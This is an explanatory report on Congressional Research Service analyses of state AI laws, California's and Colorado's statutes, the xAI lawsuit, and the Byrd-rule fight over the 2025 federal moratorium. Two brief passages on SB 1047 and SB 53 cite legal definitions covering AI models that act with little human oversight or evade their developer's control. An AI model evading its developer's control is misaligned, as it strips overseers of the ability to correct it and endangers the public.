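# Congressional Research Service Analysis of State AI Laws and Federal Preemption

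## What is the Congressional Research Service, and what has it published on state AI laws?

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is the nonpartisan research staff of the United States Congress. Its analysts, lawyers and librarians work within the Library of Congress and prepare research for members and committees. A 2018 law requires CRS to publish its reports online. CRS's recent work on artificial intelligence (AI) covers a period when Congress passed no broad AI law, states passed many of their own, and the White House and some members of Congress tried to stop the states.

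The Congressional Research Service (CRS) does not recommend policy. In the disclaimer at the end of its products, including *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a short list of its AI work, CRS calls itself "nonpartisan shared staff" and says it works solely at the behest and under the direction of Congress. The same report may go to a senator who wants to block state AI laws and to one who wants to copy them, so a report that took one senator's side would be of little use to the other. CRS therefore writes that Congress "might consider" an option, or that proponents "assert" a benefit and opponents a cost. Anyone who quotes CRS as favoring or opposing a measure has probably mistaken an argument it reported for its own finding.

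The prefix of a CRS product number shows the product's format. A Report (R, or RL in an older series) is long and footnoted, and CRS may revise it under the same number for years. An In Focus (IF) is a two-page briefing. An Insight (IN) is a short note, often on something in the news. A Legal Sidebar (LSB) is a similarly short note by CRS attorneys on a legal question or a recent case. CRS also makes videos, podcasts and infographics.

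### Terms and dates

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Budget reconciliation is a procedure that lets certain budget bills pass the Senate by simple majority, without the 60 votes otherwise needed to end debate. The moratorium was a 2025 proposal in the reconciliation bill H.R. 1 (the One Big Beautiful Bill Act) to stop states and localities from enforcing most AI-specific laws. Its first version would have lasted ten years.

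- May 2024: Colorado enacts SB 24-205, its AI Act, a consumer-protection law.
- May to July 2025: The House passes H.R. 1 with the moratorium on May 22. The Senate strikes it on July 1, which Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls a clear rejection; the vote was 99–1, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*.
- December 2025: House Republicans fail to put the moratorium into the annual defense bill, and on December 11 President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws, as The Spokesman-Review reported.
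- March to June 2026: The White House publishes a framework for a preemption law on March 20. In April a federal court blocks enforcement of Colorado's act, as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan release a draft bill with three years of preemption, the subject of Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).
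- August to November 2026: Colorado's attorney general proposes rules for the state's AI law on August 11, according to the law firm Proskauer, and CRS updates its list of AI products on November 20.

### What CRS has and has not covered

That list is the best guide to what CRS has published. Laurie Harris, a science and technology analyst, and Rachael Roan, a research librarian, turned it from an Insight into a Report in April 2026. The November update, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has about 75 entries, up from about 45 in April. None of the titles concerns the moratorium, the December 2025 executive order or the preemption bills of 2026. (An In Focus on Executive Order 14409 deals with a different order.) CRS did add papers on other AI topics in those months, including biosecurity, AI investment and the water use of data centers.

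The list omits products that discuss AI only briefly. CRS also answers requests from members in confidential memoranda, so members may well have received advice on the moratorium that the public has not seen.

The Congressional Research Service's broadest publication on the subject is *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), number R48555, in which Harris describes a few state laws and reports the main complaint about them. Two products from August 2026 deal with state law in narrower fields. A report by Dominique Greene-Sanders covers companion chatbots (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), a Legal Sidebar by Wen Shen and colleagues, covers liability and briefly describes the December 2025 order near the end. An In Focus on Congress's authority over data centers, which the news service Legis1 summarized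 in September, covers the buildings and their demand for power and water rather than state AI laws. The state "moratoriums" it mentions are a response to data-center development.

CRS has published only general guides to the two legal questions at the center of the 2025 fight over the moratorium. RL30862 explains the Byrd rule, the Senate rule against non-budgetary provisions in reconciliation bills. R45825, *Federal Preemption: A Legal Primer*, which the Future of Privacy Forum recommends in its July 2019 version, covers preemption doctrine across federal law. *Preemption and Privacy Law* (Linebaugh, 2025) is more closely related to the AI debate, because Congress has long faced the same choice between national and state rules for consumer data. None of these reports reaches a conclusion about the moratorium, and the conclusions of analyses that apply them to it are not CRS's own.

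| Number | Author | Date | Bearing on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| IN12458 | Harris and Roan | February 12, 2025 | Early list of AI products |
| R48555 | Harris | June 4, 2025 | AI regulation in general; examples of state laws; the patchwork argument |
| R48667 | Linebaugh | August 29, 2025 | How Congress can limit or widen preemption in a privacy law |
| R48909 | Harris and Roan | April 14, 2026; updated November 20, 2026 | Current list of AI products |
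| LSB11467 | Shen and colleagues | August 10, 2026 | State liability law for AI in health; the December 2025 order in brief |
| R49189 | Greene-Sanders | August 14, 2026 | State chatbot and privacy laws |
| IF13306 | Andrew Coghlan | September 3, 2026 | Congress's authority over data centers |
| R49490 | Abigail Graber | 2026 | Legal principles of algorithmic discrimination |
| RL30862 | Bill Heniff Jr. | Standing guide | The Byrd rule; no AI-specific analysis |
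| R45825 | Jay Sykes and colleagues | First issued July 2019 | Preemption doctrine; no AI-specific analysis |

### The argument of R48555

Harris begins by noting that fewer than 30 of the hundreds of bills introduced since 2017 containing the term "artificial intelligence" had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those were provisions in spending or defense bills. The most expansive law, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, set up a coordinating office, an advisory committee and support for research institutes. No federal statute gave an agency broad authority to regulate AI.

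Presidents had filled some of the gaps in federal law with executive orders, which later presidents can easily undo. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report to the government on certain models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. That left the existing laws that agencies applied, some study of whether agencies needed more, and voluntary commitments from industry.

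Meanwhile, states were writing their own laws. According to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited by Harris, legislators in at least 48 states and Puerto Rico had introduced more than 1,000 bills mentioning AI in 2025 by late April. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer put "1,000 AI Bills" in the title of a May 2025 article urging Congress to preempt state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, cites the article in its analysis of the moratorium. The count is a weak measure of regulation because, as Harris notes, it includes commemorative resolutions and proposals for study groups, and most bills in any legislature never pass. Harris also gives examples of enacted cross-sector laws from California, Colorado and Washington.

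Harris reports that supporters of broad federal AI rules expect them to reduce legal uncertainty for developers and raise public trust. Opponents argue that companies are already regulating themselves and that new rules would slow American firms while China catches up. Other analysts say regulation and innovation are compatible, and want rules targeted to specific technologies and uses.

Congress would also have to choose what to regulate. It could regulate the technology itself, as Biden's order did with its computing threshold. Such a rule can be precise, but it becomes outdated quickly. The threshold was reportedly above every model in use when the order came out, and xAI's Grok-3 had passed it by May 2025. Congress could instead regulate uses of AI across the whole economy. The proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act would have had the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection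 agency, require large companies to assess the effects of their automated decisions. Critics pointed out that small companies also sell such systems, including to state and local governments. Congress could also write narrower rules for single sectors such as finance, elections or health care.

From there Harris sets out options for Congress, which it could combine:

- It could rely on existing authorities. The FTC had already used its own against the drugstore chain Rite Aid, which in 2023 accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition. Congress could add to this by requiring agencies to explain how their current rules apply to AI, or by ordering a joint framework like the one that has governed biotechnology since 1986.
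- It could create new authorities, for example to require impact assessments, outside audits or labels on AI-generated content. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023; analysts worried that licensing would shut out startups and open-source developers.
- It could support development, through technical guidance, shared computing resources for researchers, or "sandboxes" in which companies test products under a regulator's eye with relief from some rules.

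Harris adds a discussion of coordination with other countries but does not list preempting state law as an option. The words "preemption" and "moratorium" do not occur in the June 4 text, although the House had passed the moratorium thirteen days earlier and Harris's footnotes cite a web page updated on May 28. The report may have been too far through review to add a new bill. CRS does not appear to have covered the topic in a later version, judging by the report's place in the November 2026 list, which CRS orders by date. R48555 is therefore good evidence of how CRS framed the background to the moratorium, but it does not show what CRS thought about the moratorium's legality.

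### The patchwork argument

R48555 contains the complaint that became the moratorium's main justification. Critics use "patchwork" to describe AI rules that differ from state to state, so that a company operating nationally must comply with each set separately. According to Harris, if Congress leaves things as they are, states will keep legislating and companies will have to spend money evaluating and complying with each state's rules. Smaller companies and startups will probably suffer most, because they lack the lawyers and funds of a large firm.

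The reasoning is plausible, but Harris attributes the core of it to critics, gives no estimate of the cost and does not footnote the passage. The argument is also not enough to justify a moratorium, because it supports a single set of rules, which could be strict. Harris reports almost the same point in defense of the European Union's AI Act, one of the more demanding AI laws, saying that developers may benefit from one standard instead of different rules in each member country. The moratorium would have removed differences between states without creating a federal standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepted that federal preemption would "in principle" make rules more consistent and compliance simpler, and the argument supports little more than that.

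The patchwork argument has nonetheless become the standard case against state AI laws. President Trump cited the risk of a patchwork when he signed the December 2025 order, The Spokesman-Review reported, and by August 2026 CRS was also making the argument slightly more strongly. Greene-Sanders counts more than 10 states with laws on AI chatbots, most of which take effect from 2027, and at least 19 with comprehensive privacy laws. Congress may defer to the states, Greene-Sanders writes, but platforms may then have to navigate a patchwork of requirements, with administrative burdens and implementation costs, and differing disclosure rules may confuse the industry.

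Harris reported what critics assert, but Greene-Sanders makes the prediction in CRS's own voice. The prediction is still hedged with "may" and "could" and still has no figure. Greene-Sanders then lists possible federal requirements, such as user consent to data collection, limits on how long companies keep conversations, a right to delete them, and labels telling users that they are talking to a machine. Greene-Sanders refers readers in a footnote to Linebaugh's report on privacy for the separate question of whether such rules should replace state law or add to it.

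## Which state AI laws does CRS describe, and what has become of them?

Almost everything R48555 contains on state law is in a text box of less than a page. Harris begins it with the count of more than 1,000 state AI bills, some of which would have required labels on political advertisements or mental health chatbots. The Congressional Research Service box then gives examples from three states:

- California enacted SB 942, under which developers of generative AI must digitally mark its output, and AB 2013, under which they must disclose what data they trained it on. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a safety-testing bill for the largest models.
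- Colorado enacted SB 24-205, on consumer protection, safety and disclosure. A task force created by a second law recommended clarifying the first in February 2025.
- Washington enacted ESSB 5838, which set up a task force to study AI and recommend legislation.

Harris introduces these as enacted "cross-sector" laws that affect private developers and deployers. A developer builds an AI system, and a deployer uses it to serve people or make decisions about them. That description is imprecise because SB 1047 never became law and Washington's act imposes no duty on any company.

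Eighteen months later, the Colorado entry is out of date because the legislature has replaced the act. The California entries are still correct, but they predate SB 53, the 2025 successor to SB 1047.

### Sorting the laws by what they regulate

R48555 describes three approaches to regulation: regulating AI technology itself, regulating its use across sectors, and regulating its use within one sector. Harris applies these categories only to federal activity, but they also work well for classifying the state laws.

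| Law | What triggers its duties | Approach | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Computing power and cost of training | Technology | Vetoed September 29, 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Computing power, plus revenue for the heavier duties | Technology | Took effect January 1, 2026 |
| California SB 942 | A generative AI system with over 1 million monthly users | Technology | Start date moved to August 2, 2026 |
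| California AB 2013 | Public release of a generative AI system | Technology | Took effect January 1, 2026 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Use in an important decision about a person | Use across sectors | Enforcement halted April 2026; replaced |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Use in an important decision about a person | Use across sectors | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Washington ESSB 5838 | None | Study only | Final report due July 1, 2026 |

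SB 942 and AB 2013 belong in the technology group because their duties apply to generative AI however it is used. Harris puts a similar federal bill there, the AI Disclosure Act of 2023, which would have required a disclaimer on all generative AI output. SB 942 covers images, video and audio but not text, so it is narrower than CRS's phrase "digitally mark AI outputs" suggests. Large providers must embed a hidden marker in such content, give users the option of a visible label, and offer a free tool that detects the provider's own output. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed SB 942's start by seven months and added duties that start later for large online platforms and camera makers. AB 2013 requires developers to post a summary of their training data on their websites, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material.

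None of CRS's state examples regulates AI in only one sector. Colorado's acts most resemble the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act, which also centered on decisions about matters like jobs, loans, housing and health care.

### SB 1047 and computing power

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. It would also have covered a modified version of a covered model if the additional training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The 10^26 threshold matched the one in President Biden's 2023 order. The cost test would have protected smaller developers, because more of them can reach 10^26 operations as computing gets cheaper, but few will ever spend $100 million on one model.

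The bill's duties would have begun before training, although CRS summarizes it as requiring developers to test these models before release. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft of the model and the ability to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk of such a harm. Developers would also have needed yearly outside audits and would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

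Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Harris mentions both but omits a third kind, damage on that scale by a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The term also covered other harms of comparable severity.

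The attorney general could have sued over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum fine would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat.

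States can use computing power to identify models that may be dangerous before anyone has used them. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, and someone planning an attack would not complete an impact assessment. If the danger lies in what a model can do for anyone who obtains it, the state has to regulate the developer before the model is released. Computing power predicts capability only roughly, but a developer can calculate it before training starts.

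In his veto message of September 29, 2024, Newsom criticized this choice. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it set strict standards for even the most basic functions of a large model.

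The objection about small models is serious even on the bill's own terms, since a small model specialized in biology could matter more for weapons than a large chatbot. The point about settings would be a good reason to reject a compute threshold in a law about biased lending, but it is weaker here because there is no regulated "setting" in which someone builds a weapon. Newsom accepted in his message that a California-only approach might be warranted, especially if Congress did not act, but he asked that it be based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

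### SB 53, the successor

Newsom convened a group of academic experts, who published their report in June 2025. On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which Wiener also wrote. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaces the $100 million cost test with a test of company size. The heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

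Those large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone make or use weapons or by evading its developer's control. All developers above the computing threshold must publish a report when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

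SB 53 mostly relies on developers to publish their own standards and holds them to what they publish. It does not require a shutdown capability or outside audits, and it does not prohibit the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. This addresses Newsom's complaint about strict standards but not his complaint about small models, which the law does not cover however dangerous they are. A reader who saw only the CRS box would conclude that California considered regulating the most powerful models and decided against it, which was a fair description in June 2025 but was wrong by October.

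### Colorado and the decision being made

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, defined a "high-risk" system as one that made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". A decision was consequential if it significantly affected whether, or on what terms, a person got education, a job, a loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or an essential government service.

Model size was irrelevant under Colorado's act. The act covered a bank's credit-scoring program, even one that cost only $50,000 to train, because an applicant can lose a loan over its output. Such a program would have been far below SB 1047's thresholds. SB 1047 would have covered a $300 million chatbot that people use to write poems, if its developer also passed the computing threshold. Under Colorado's act, that chatbot would have become high-risk only when someone used it, for example, to screen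 job applicants.

The act mainly targeted "algorithmic discrimination", which KUNC's *Justice Department joins Elon Musk's xAI in effort to block Colorado AI* (2026) describes as a computer system producing biased results that disadvantage certain people. The act defined it as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of a protected trait such as age, race, sex or disability. Because the definition included "impact", it could cover a system that produced worse results for one group even if nobody intended it. The definition excluded using a system to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

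Developers and deployers both owed consumers reasonable care to prevent such discrimination, but the act divided the practical work between them:

- Developers had to give deployers documentation on the system's purpose, training data, limits and known risks, and publish a summary of the high-risk systems they offered. Within 90 days of learning that a system had caused discrimination, or probably had, they had to tell the attorney general and the deployers.
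- Deployers had to run a risk-management program, assess each system's impact at least once a year and notify people before using it to decide about them. After an unfavorable decision they owed the person the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees could escape some of these duties.

This division follows from regulating use. The developer knows how the system works, and only the deployer knows whom it has turned down.

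### Delay and litigation

The act was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. Industry criticized it, and an attempt to amend it failed in the 2025 regular session. Governor Jared Polis called a special session for August 2025, but it also produced no substantive fix. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez proposed delaying the act to June 30, 2026, days before the special session closed. Legislators accepted the delay, and a work group that included industry, consumer advocates, hospitals and schools began seeking a compromise.

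xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court on April 9, 2026, before the work group's compromise reached a vote. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) lists four constitutional grounds: free speech, due process, equal protection and the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits state burdens on interstate commerce. On free speech, xAI argued that the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would force developers to change their models' output to match the state's preferred views.

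The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, its first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the December 2025 executive order. The Justice Department (2026) alleged that the act violated equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race and sex while permitting some discrimination that served "diversity". The first objection depends on the word "impact" in the definition, and the second on the diversity exclusion.

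No court has ruled on any of this. Attorney General Phil Weiser, the defendant, joined the plaintiffs in asking for a pause. He did not intend to enforce the act, or any replacement, until "after the rulemaking process has concluded," according to the joint motion quoted in Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*. A magistrate judge granted the pause on April 27. The pause is therefore poor evidence that the 2024 act was unconstitutional, or that federal challenges to other state AI laws will succeed.

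The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars Weiser from even opening an investigation into violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's coming request for a preliminary injunction. The state therefore cannot later pursue companies for what they do in the meantime. The order also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session.

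### The replacement statute

Rodriguez introduced that replacement, SB 26-189, four days after the order. The Senate first passed it 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Under the official session law, only a few provisions took effect on signing, chiefly the attorney general's duty to write rules. The rest take effect on January 1, 2027, and apply to decisions made on or after that day. The General Assembly's page is therefore misleading in listing May 14 as the effective date.

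The repeal of the 2024 act also takes effect on January 1. On a literal reading, the old act therefore came into force on June 30, 2026 and will remain law for six months without being enforced. Lawyers tend not to mention this. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* says Colorado scrapped the act before it could take effect, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls it "never implemented", which is true in practice.

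Whether the new act applies still depends on the decision being made, but the act no longer mentions "artificial intelligence systems". The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. In R48555, Harris reports that some analysts think focusing on automated systems avoids arguments over what counts as AI. Colorado's experience suggests that this focus leads to other arguments instead, since legislators had to exclude calculators, spell-checkers and some spreadsheets by name.

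The duties apply when the technology "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that its output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome. The new law removes legal services from the list of covered fields. In insurance and health care, it largely defers to existing industry rules, so it includes some of Harris's third approach.

The larger change is to companies' obligations, which no longer include the duty of reasonable care or annual impact assessments. Developers must give deployers documentation on intended uses, training data and known limits, tell them about material updates, and keep records for three years. Deployers must post a notice that they use the technology. They must also explain in plain language, within 30 days of an adverse decision, what part the technology played and how the affected person can get more information. That person can then ask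 to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable."

Colorado now leaves discrimination to its existing civil rights laws. If someone sues under those laws over an automated decision, the new act divides fault between the developer and the deployer. The developer is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or contracted for. Neither party can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other.

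Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a problem before taking enforcement action. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the work and assumed it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee, which suggests it did not expect many cases.

According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the attorney general held a hearing on the draft rules on October 26. The rules also cover a separate Colorado law on chatbots. Business groups still object to the details. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules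 and the first obligations. Crenshaw also asked for an estimate of compliance costs, which the state had not produced. Attorney General Weiser's office had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replied that such a statement does not bind later enforcement decisions.

California's rules on automated decisions, issued under its privacy law, take effect on the same day as Colorado's act, and the differences between them illustrate the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. Zweifel-Keegan explains that California's rules apply only if the technology substantially replaces human judgment, and only to businesses above certain thresholds of revenue or data use. Colorado's act covers tools that only assist a decision, and it has no exemption for small organizations. A small employer that uses software to rank applicants but has a manager make the final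 choice could therefore have duties in Colorado and none in California.

The new act also removes much of what xAI and the Justice Department challenged. It contains no duty to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes and no exclusion for diversity efforts. The act does not cover a general-purpose chatbot such as xAI's Grok if nobody markets or configures it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids that use. xAI could still argue that the disclosure duties compel speech, and the court's order allows it to amend its complaint.

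The order gives xAI 28 days after the final rules are adopted to request an injunction. Attorney General Weiser has until January 1, 2027 to adopt them. If he takes all of that time, xAI can file as late as January 29, and the state will be unable to pursue anything that happens before the court rules or in the two weeks after.

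## Could Congress suspend state AI laws through a budget bill?

In May 2025, a House majority supported stopping enforcement of state AI laws like Colorado's. An ordinary bill to do so almost certainly could not have won 60 votes in the Senate, which is probably why House Republicans put the moratorium in H.R. 1, the reconciliation bill. The Byrd rule would probably have kept the House version out of the bill. The Senate version, rewritten as a condition on broadband grants, passed the parliamentarian's review twice, but senators then voted to remove it.

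### How the Byrd rule works

The Senate limits debate on a reconciliation bill to 20 hours, so opponents cannot filibuster it. In the early 1980s, committees began using such bills for favored measures that had little to do with the budget. Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia counted 122 extraneous items in one bill in October 1985, and the Senate adopted his rule against them 96–0, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2022). Congress made the rule permanent in 1990, and it is now section 313 of the Congressional Budget Act (2 U.S.C. 644).

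A newer guide, the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025), came out seven weeks after the Senate's vote on the moratorium but does not mention it. Under the statute, as the guide explains, a provision is extraneous if it meets any one of six definitions:

- (A) It does not change outlays (money the Treasury pays out) or revenues, including through the terms and conditions on which the government spends or collects money.
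- (B) It raises outlays or cuts revenues when the committee responsible has missed its budget target.
- (C) It lies outside that committee's jurisdiction.
- (D) It changes outlays or revenues, but the change is "merely incidental" to its non-budgetary parts.
- (E) It adds to the deficit in years beyond those the bill covers, and the rest of the committee's title does not make up the difference.
- (F) It makes recommendations on Social Security's retirement, survivors or disability programs.

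The rule applies only if a senator raises a point of order against particular text, which can be as short as one word. The presiding officer then decides, on the parliamentarian's advice. If the senator wins, that text is removed and the rest of the bill stays. Supporters of the text can move to waive the rule before the decision or appeal afterwards, and either takes 60 votes. Waiving the rule means accepting that the text violates it, while a successful appeal changes how the Senate interprets the rule in future. These attempts rarely succeed. By August 2022, senators had raised 83 points of order and won 73 at least in part, and only 9 of 69 waiver motions had passed.

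Most Byrd rule review takes place before a bill reaches the floor. Senate staff take disputed provisions to the parliamentarian in what they call a "Byrd bath", and drafters remove or rewrite whatever is likely to fail. The process produces no formal precedent and usually no published reasons. The parliamentarian's advice does not bind the presiding officer, but senators normally follow it. Majority Leader John Thune had said earlier in 2025 that overruling the parliamentarian would be "totally akin to killing the filibuster."

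Tests A and D mattered most for the moratorium. Test A usually depends on an estimate from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), although under a 1993 precedent a provision can pass if CBO confirms that it has an effect but can't put a number on it. A provision may also pass as one of the "terms and conditions" of spending. The statute does not define that phrase, but parliamentarians have read it to mean something needed to determine how the government distributes or collects money. CRS describes a practical check, which is to delete the term and see whether projected spending or revenue changes. If neither changes, the term is arguably extraneous. Eligibility rules and benefit formulas usually pass.

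Test D compares a provision's budgetary effect with its policy effect, and it causes many of the disputes. A provision with a large budgetary effect can still fail if its policy effect is larger. In 2015 the House voted to repeal the part of the Affordable Care Act that required most Americans to have health insurance. Repealing this mandate and a similar one on employers would have saved about $147 billion over ten years, but the parliamentarian advised that the effect on 270 million people "dwarfed" the savings. The Senate then kept the mandate and cut the penalty for ignoring it to zero. The parliamentarian accepted this version because the penalty was budgetary and Congress had adjusted it through reconciliation before. Some people argued that the two versions amounted to the same policy.

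### The House ban and the Senate condition

Section 43201 of the House bill gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal information technology with commercial AI. Subsection (c) barred states and localities from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed out in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that states and localities could still have passed such laws. The House passed the package 215–214 on May 22, according to the law firm DLA Piper.

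Without the ban in subsection (c), the Commerce Department would still have had the same $500 million for the same computer systems. Supporters connected the ban to the spending by arguing that the department could not modernize and adopt AI with a patchwork of state laws in the way, according to IT Brew's *How House Republicans are trying to modernize the Commerce Department* (2025). State rules might conceivably raise the prices federal agencies pay, but Weil (2025) called that kind of effect "highly attenuated" in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*. Even a confirmed effect would still have had to pass test D.

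The House text was in serious trouble there. Weil compared it with two proposals that the parliamentarian had advised against in 2021, a higher minimum wage and legal status for some undocumented immigrants. Both had a clearer link to the budget than the moratorium did. CBO had estimated that a nearly identical minimum-wage bill would add $76.9 billion to deficits over ten years. If an effect that large was merely incidental to labor policy, a small and speculative saving on software could hardly outweigh a ten-year halt to most state regulation of AI. Roll Call reported that Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee and supported the moratorium, had acknowledged that a Byrd rule challenge was possible.

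Cruz released a different text on June 5. The advocacy group TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reprints it in full. The text added $500 million to BEAD, the $42.45 billion program that gives states money for high-speed internet, and let states use the program for AI infrastructure. Subsection (q) contained the ten-year moratorium, and subsection (p) barred the Commerce Department from committing BEAD money to a state that did not comply with the moratorium.

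The drafting was flawed because subsection (q) prohibited enforcement by any "eligible entity", which meant every state, whether or not it took the money. Nicole Alvarez of the Center for American Progress argued in *The Senate's AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients* that this made the provision a nationwide ban, with the loss of grants as an added penalty. On that reading, the new text had the same Byrd rule problem as the House's.

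On June 25, the committee published a revision that dealt with this. It renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and applied it only to states that had BEAD money committed to them after the bill became law.

| | House, May 22 | Senate, June 5 | Senate, June 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New money | $500 million for federal IT | $500 million for BEAD | $500 million for BEAD |
| States that must stop enforcing | All | All, on a literal reading | Those receiving newly committed BEAD money |
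| Test A: is the moratorium a term of the spending? | No; the department spends the same money without it | Partly; it limits who can get grants but also binds states that refuse them | Yes; it works as an eligibility rule |
| Test D: is the budget effect merely incidental? | Almost certainly | Probably, if the ban binds every state | Arguable; states can decline |

The funding condition largely answered the objection under test A because it helped determine which states got the money. If some states refused the money and others took the refusing states' share, total spending might have been the same with or without the condition, and the deletion check would then count against it. But the condition would still have affected how the government distributed the money, as an eligibility rule does.

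Test D was harder to satisfy. Alvarez thought that even an optional version would probably fail, because its real aim was to change state policy. The health insurance case suggests that it could pass. In 2015, repealing the insurance mandate failed the test but removing its financial penalty passed, although the practical effects were similar. The House moratorium resembled the repeal because it directly changed the law for everyone. The Senate version worked through a grant, and a state that declined it could keep its laws.

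Parliamentarian Elizabeth MacDonough sided with Cruz. Senate Budget Committee Democrats announced on June 21 that the provision would not face a 60-vote point of order, according to MLex's *Proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement survives US Senate's Byrd rule* (2025). Lawyers at Covington, writing in Inside Global Tech, called the ruling a surprise. Critics had relied on the June 5 text, but MacDonough had probably approved the revision. On June 24, a day before the committee published the revised text, MLex's *Reconciliation bill text details changes to planned pause* (2025) described it as the version that complied with the Byrd rule.

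### New money or the whole program?

Senators then argued about how much money the condition covered. The Commerce Department had already "obligated" the original $42.45 billion, meaning it had legally committed the money to states, but the states still needed federal approval before spending it on construction.

Cruz's committee said a state would have to pause its AI laws only if it chose to take money from the new $500 million. A spokesperson added that CBO had confirmed this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025). Cantwell replied that the text held the whole $42 billion "hostage".

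Adam Conner and Alvarez of the Center for American Progress make the fullest case for Cantwell's reading in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025). Subsection (p) covered money made available under "this section", which is the entire BEAD statute. The revised text also barred obligating money for spending by any "subgrantee" that did not comply. Subgrantees are the companies and other organizations that build the networks, and states had not yet committed money to them. If a state's payment to a builder counted as a new obligation, every state would have had to accept the moratorium before construction could begin.

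*Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, a memo by Cantwell, applies this to Utah, which had a $317 million allocation and a law requiring some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI. In the memo's scenario, the Commerce Department withdraws the money because Utah has not complied with the moratorium, then offers it back with the moratorium attached. The withdrawal is the weak step, because the moratorium bound only states with newly obligated money, and Utah could not have violated it if it declined the new funds. To withdraw the grant, the department would have needed to win the argument about subgrantees or find another reason, such as poor performance.

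A narrower reading fits the text better. In *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock and Arnold (2025) concluded that subsection (p) covered only new and future funding. But a separate clause let the department take back "grant funds" from a state that broke the moratorium, with no limit on when it had awarded them. A state that accepted any new money and later violated the moratorium, even by accident, could therefore have lost its entire BEAD grant. If the department had divided the $500 million in the same proportions as the original program, Utah would have put $317 million at risk by accepting less than $4 million.

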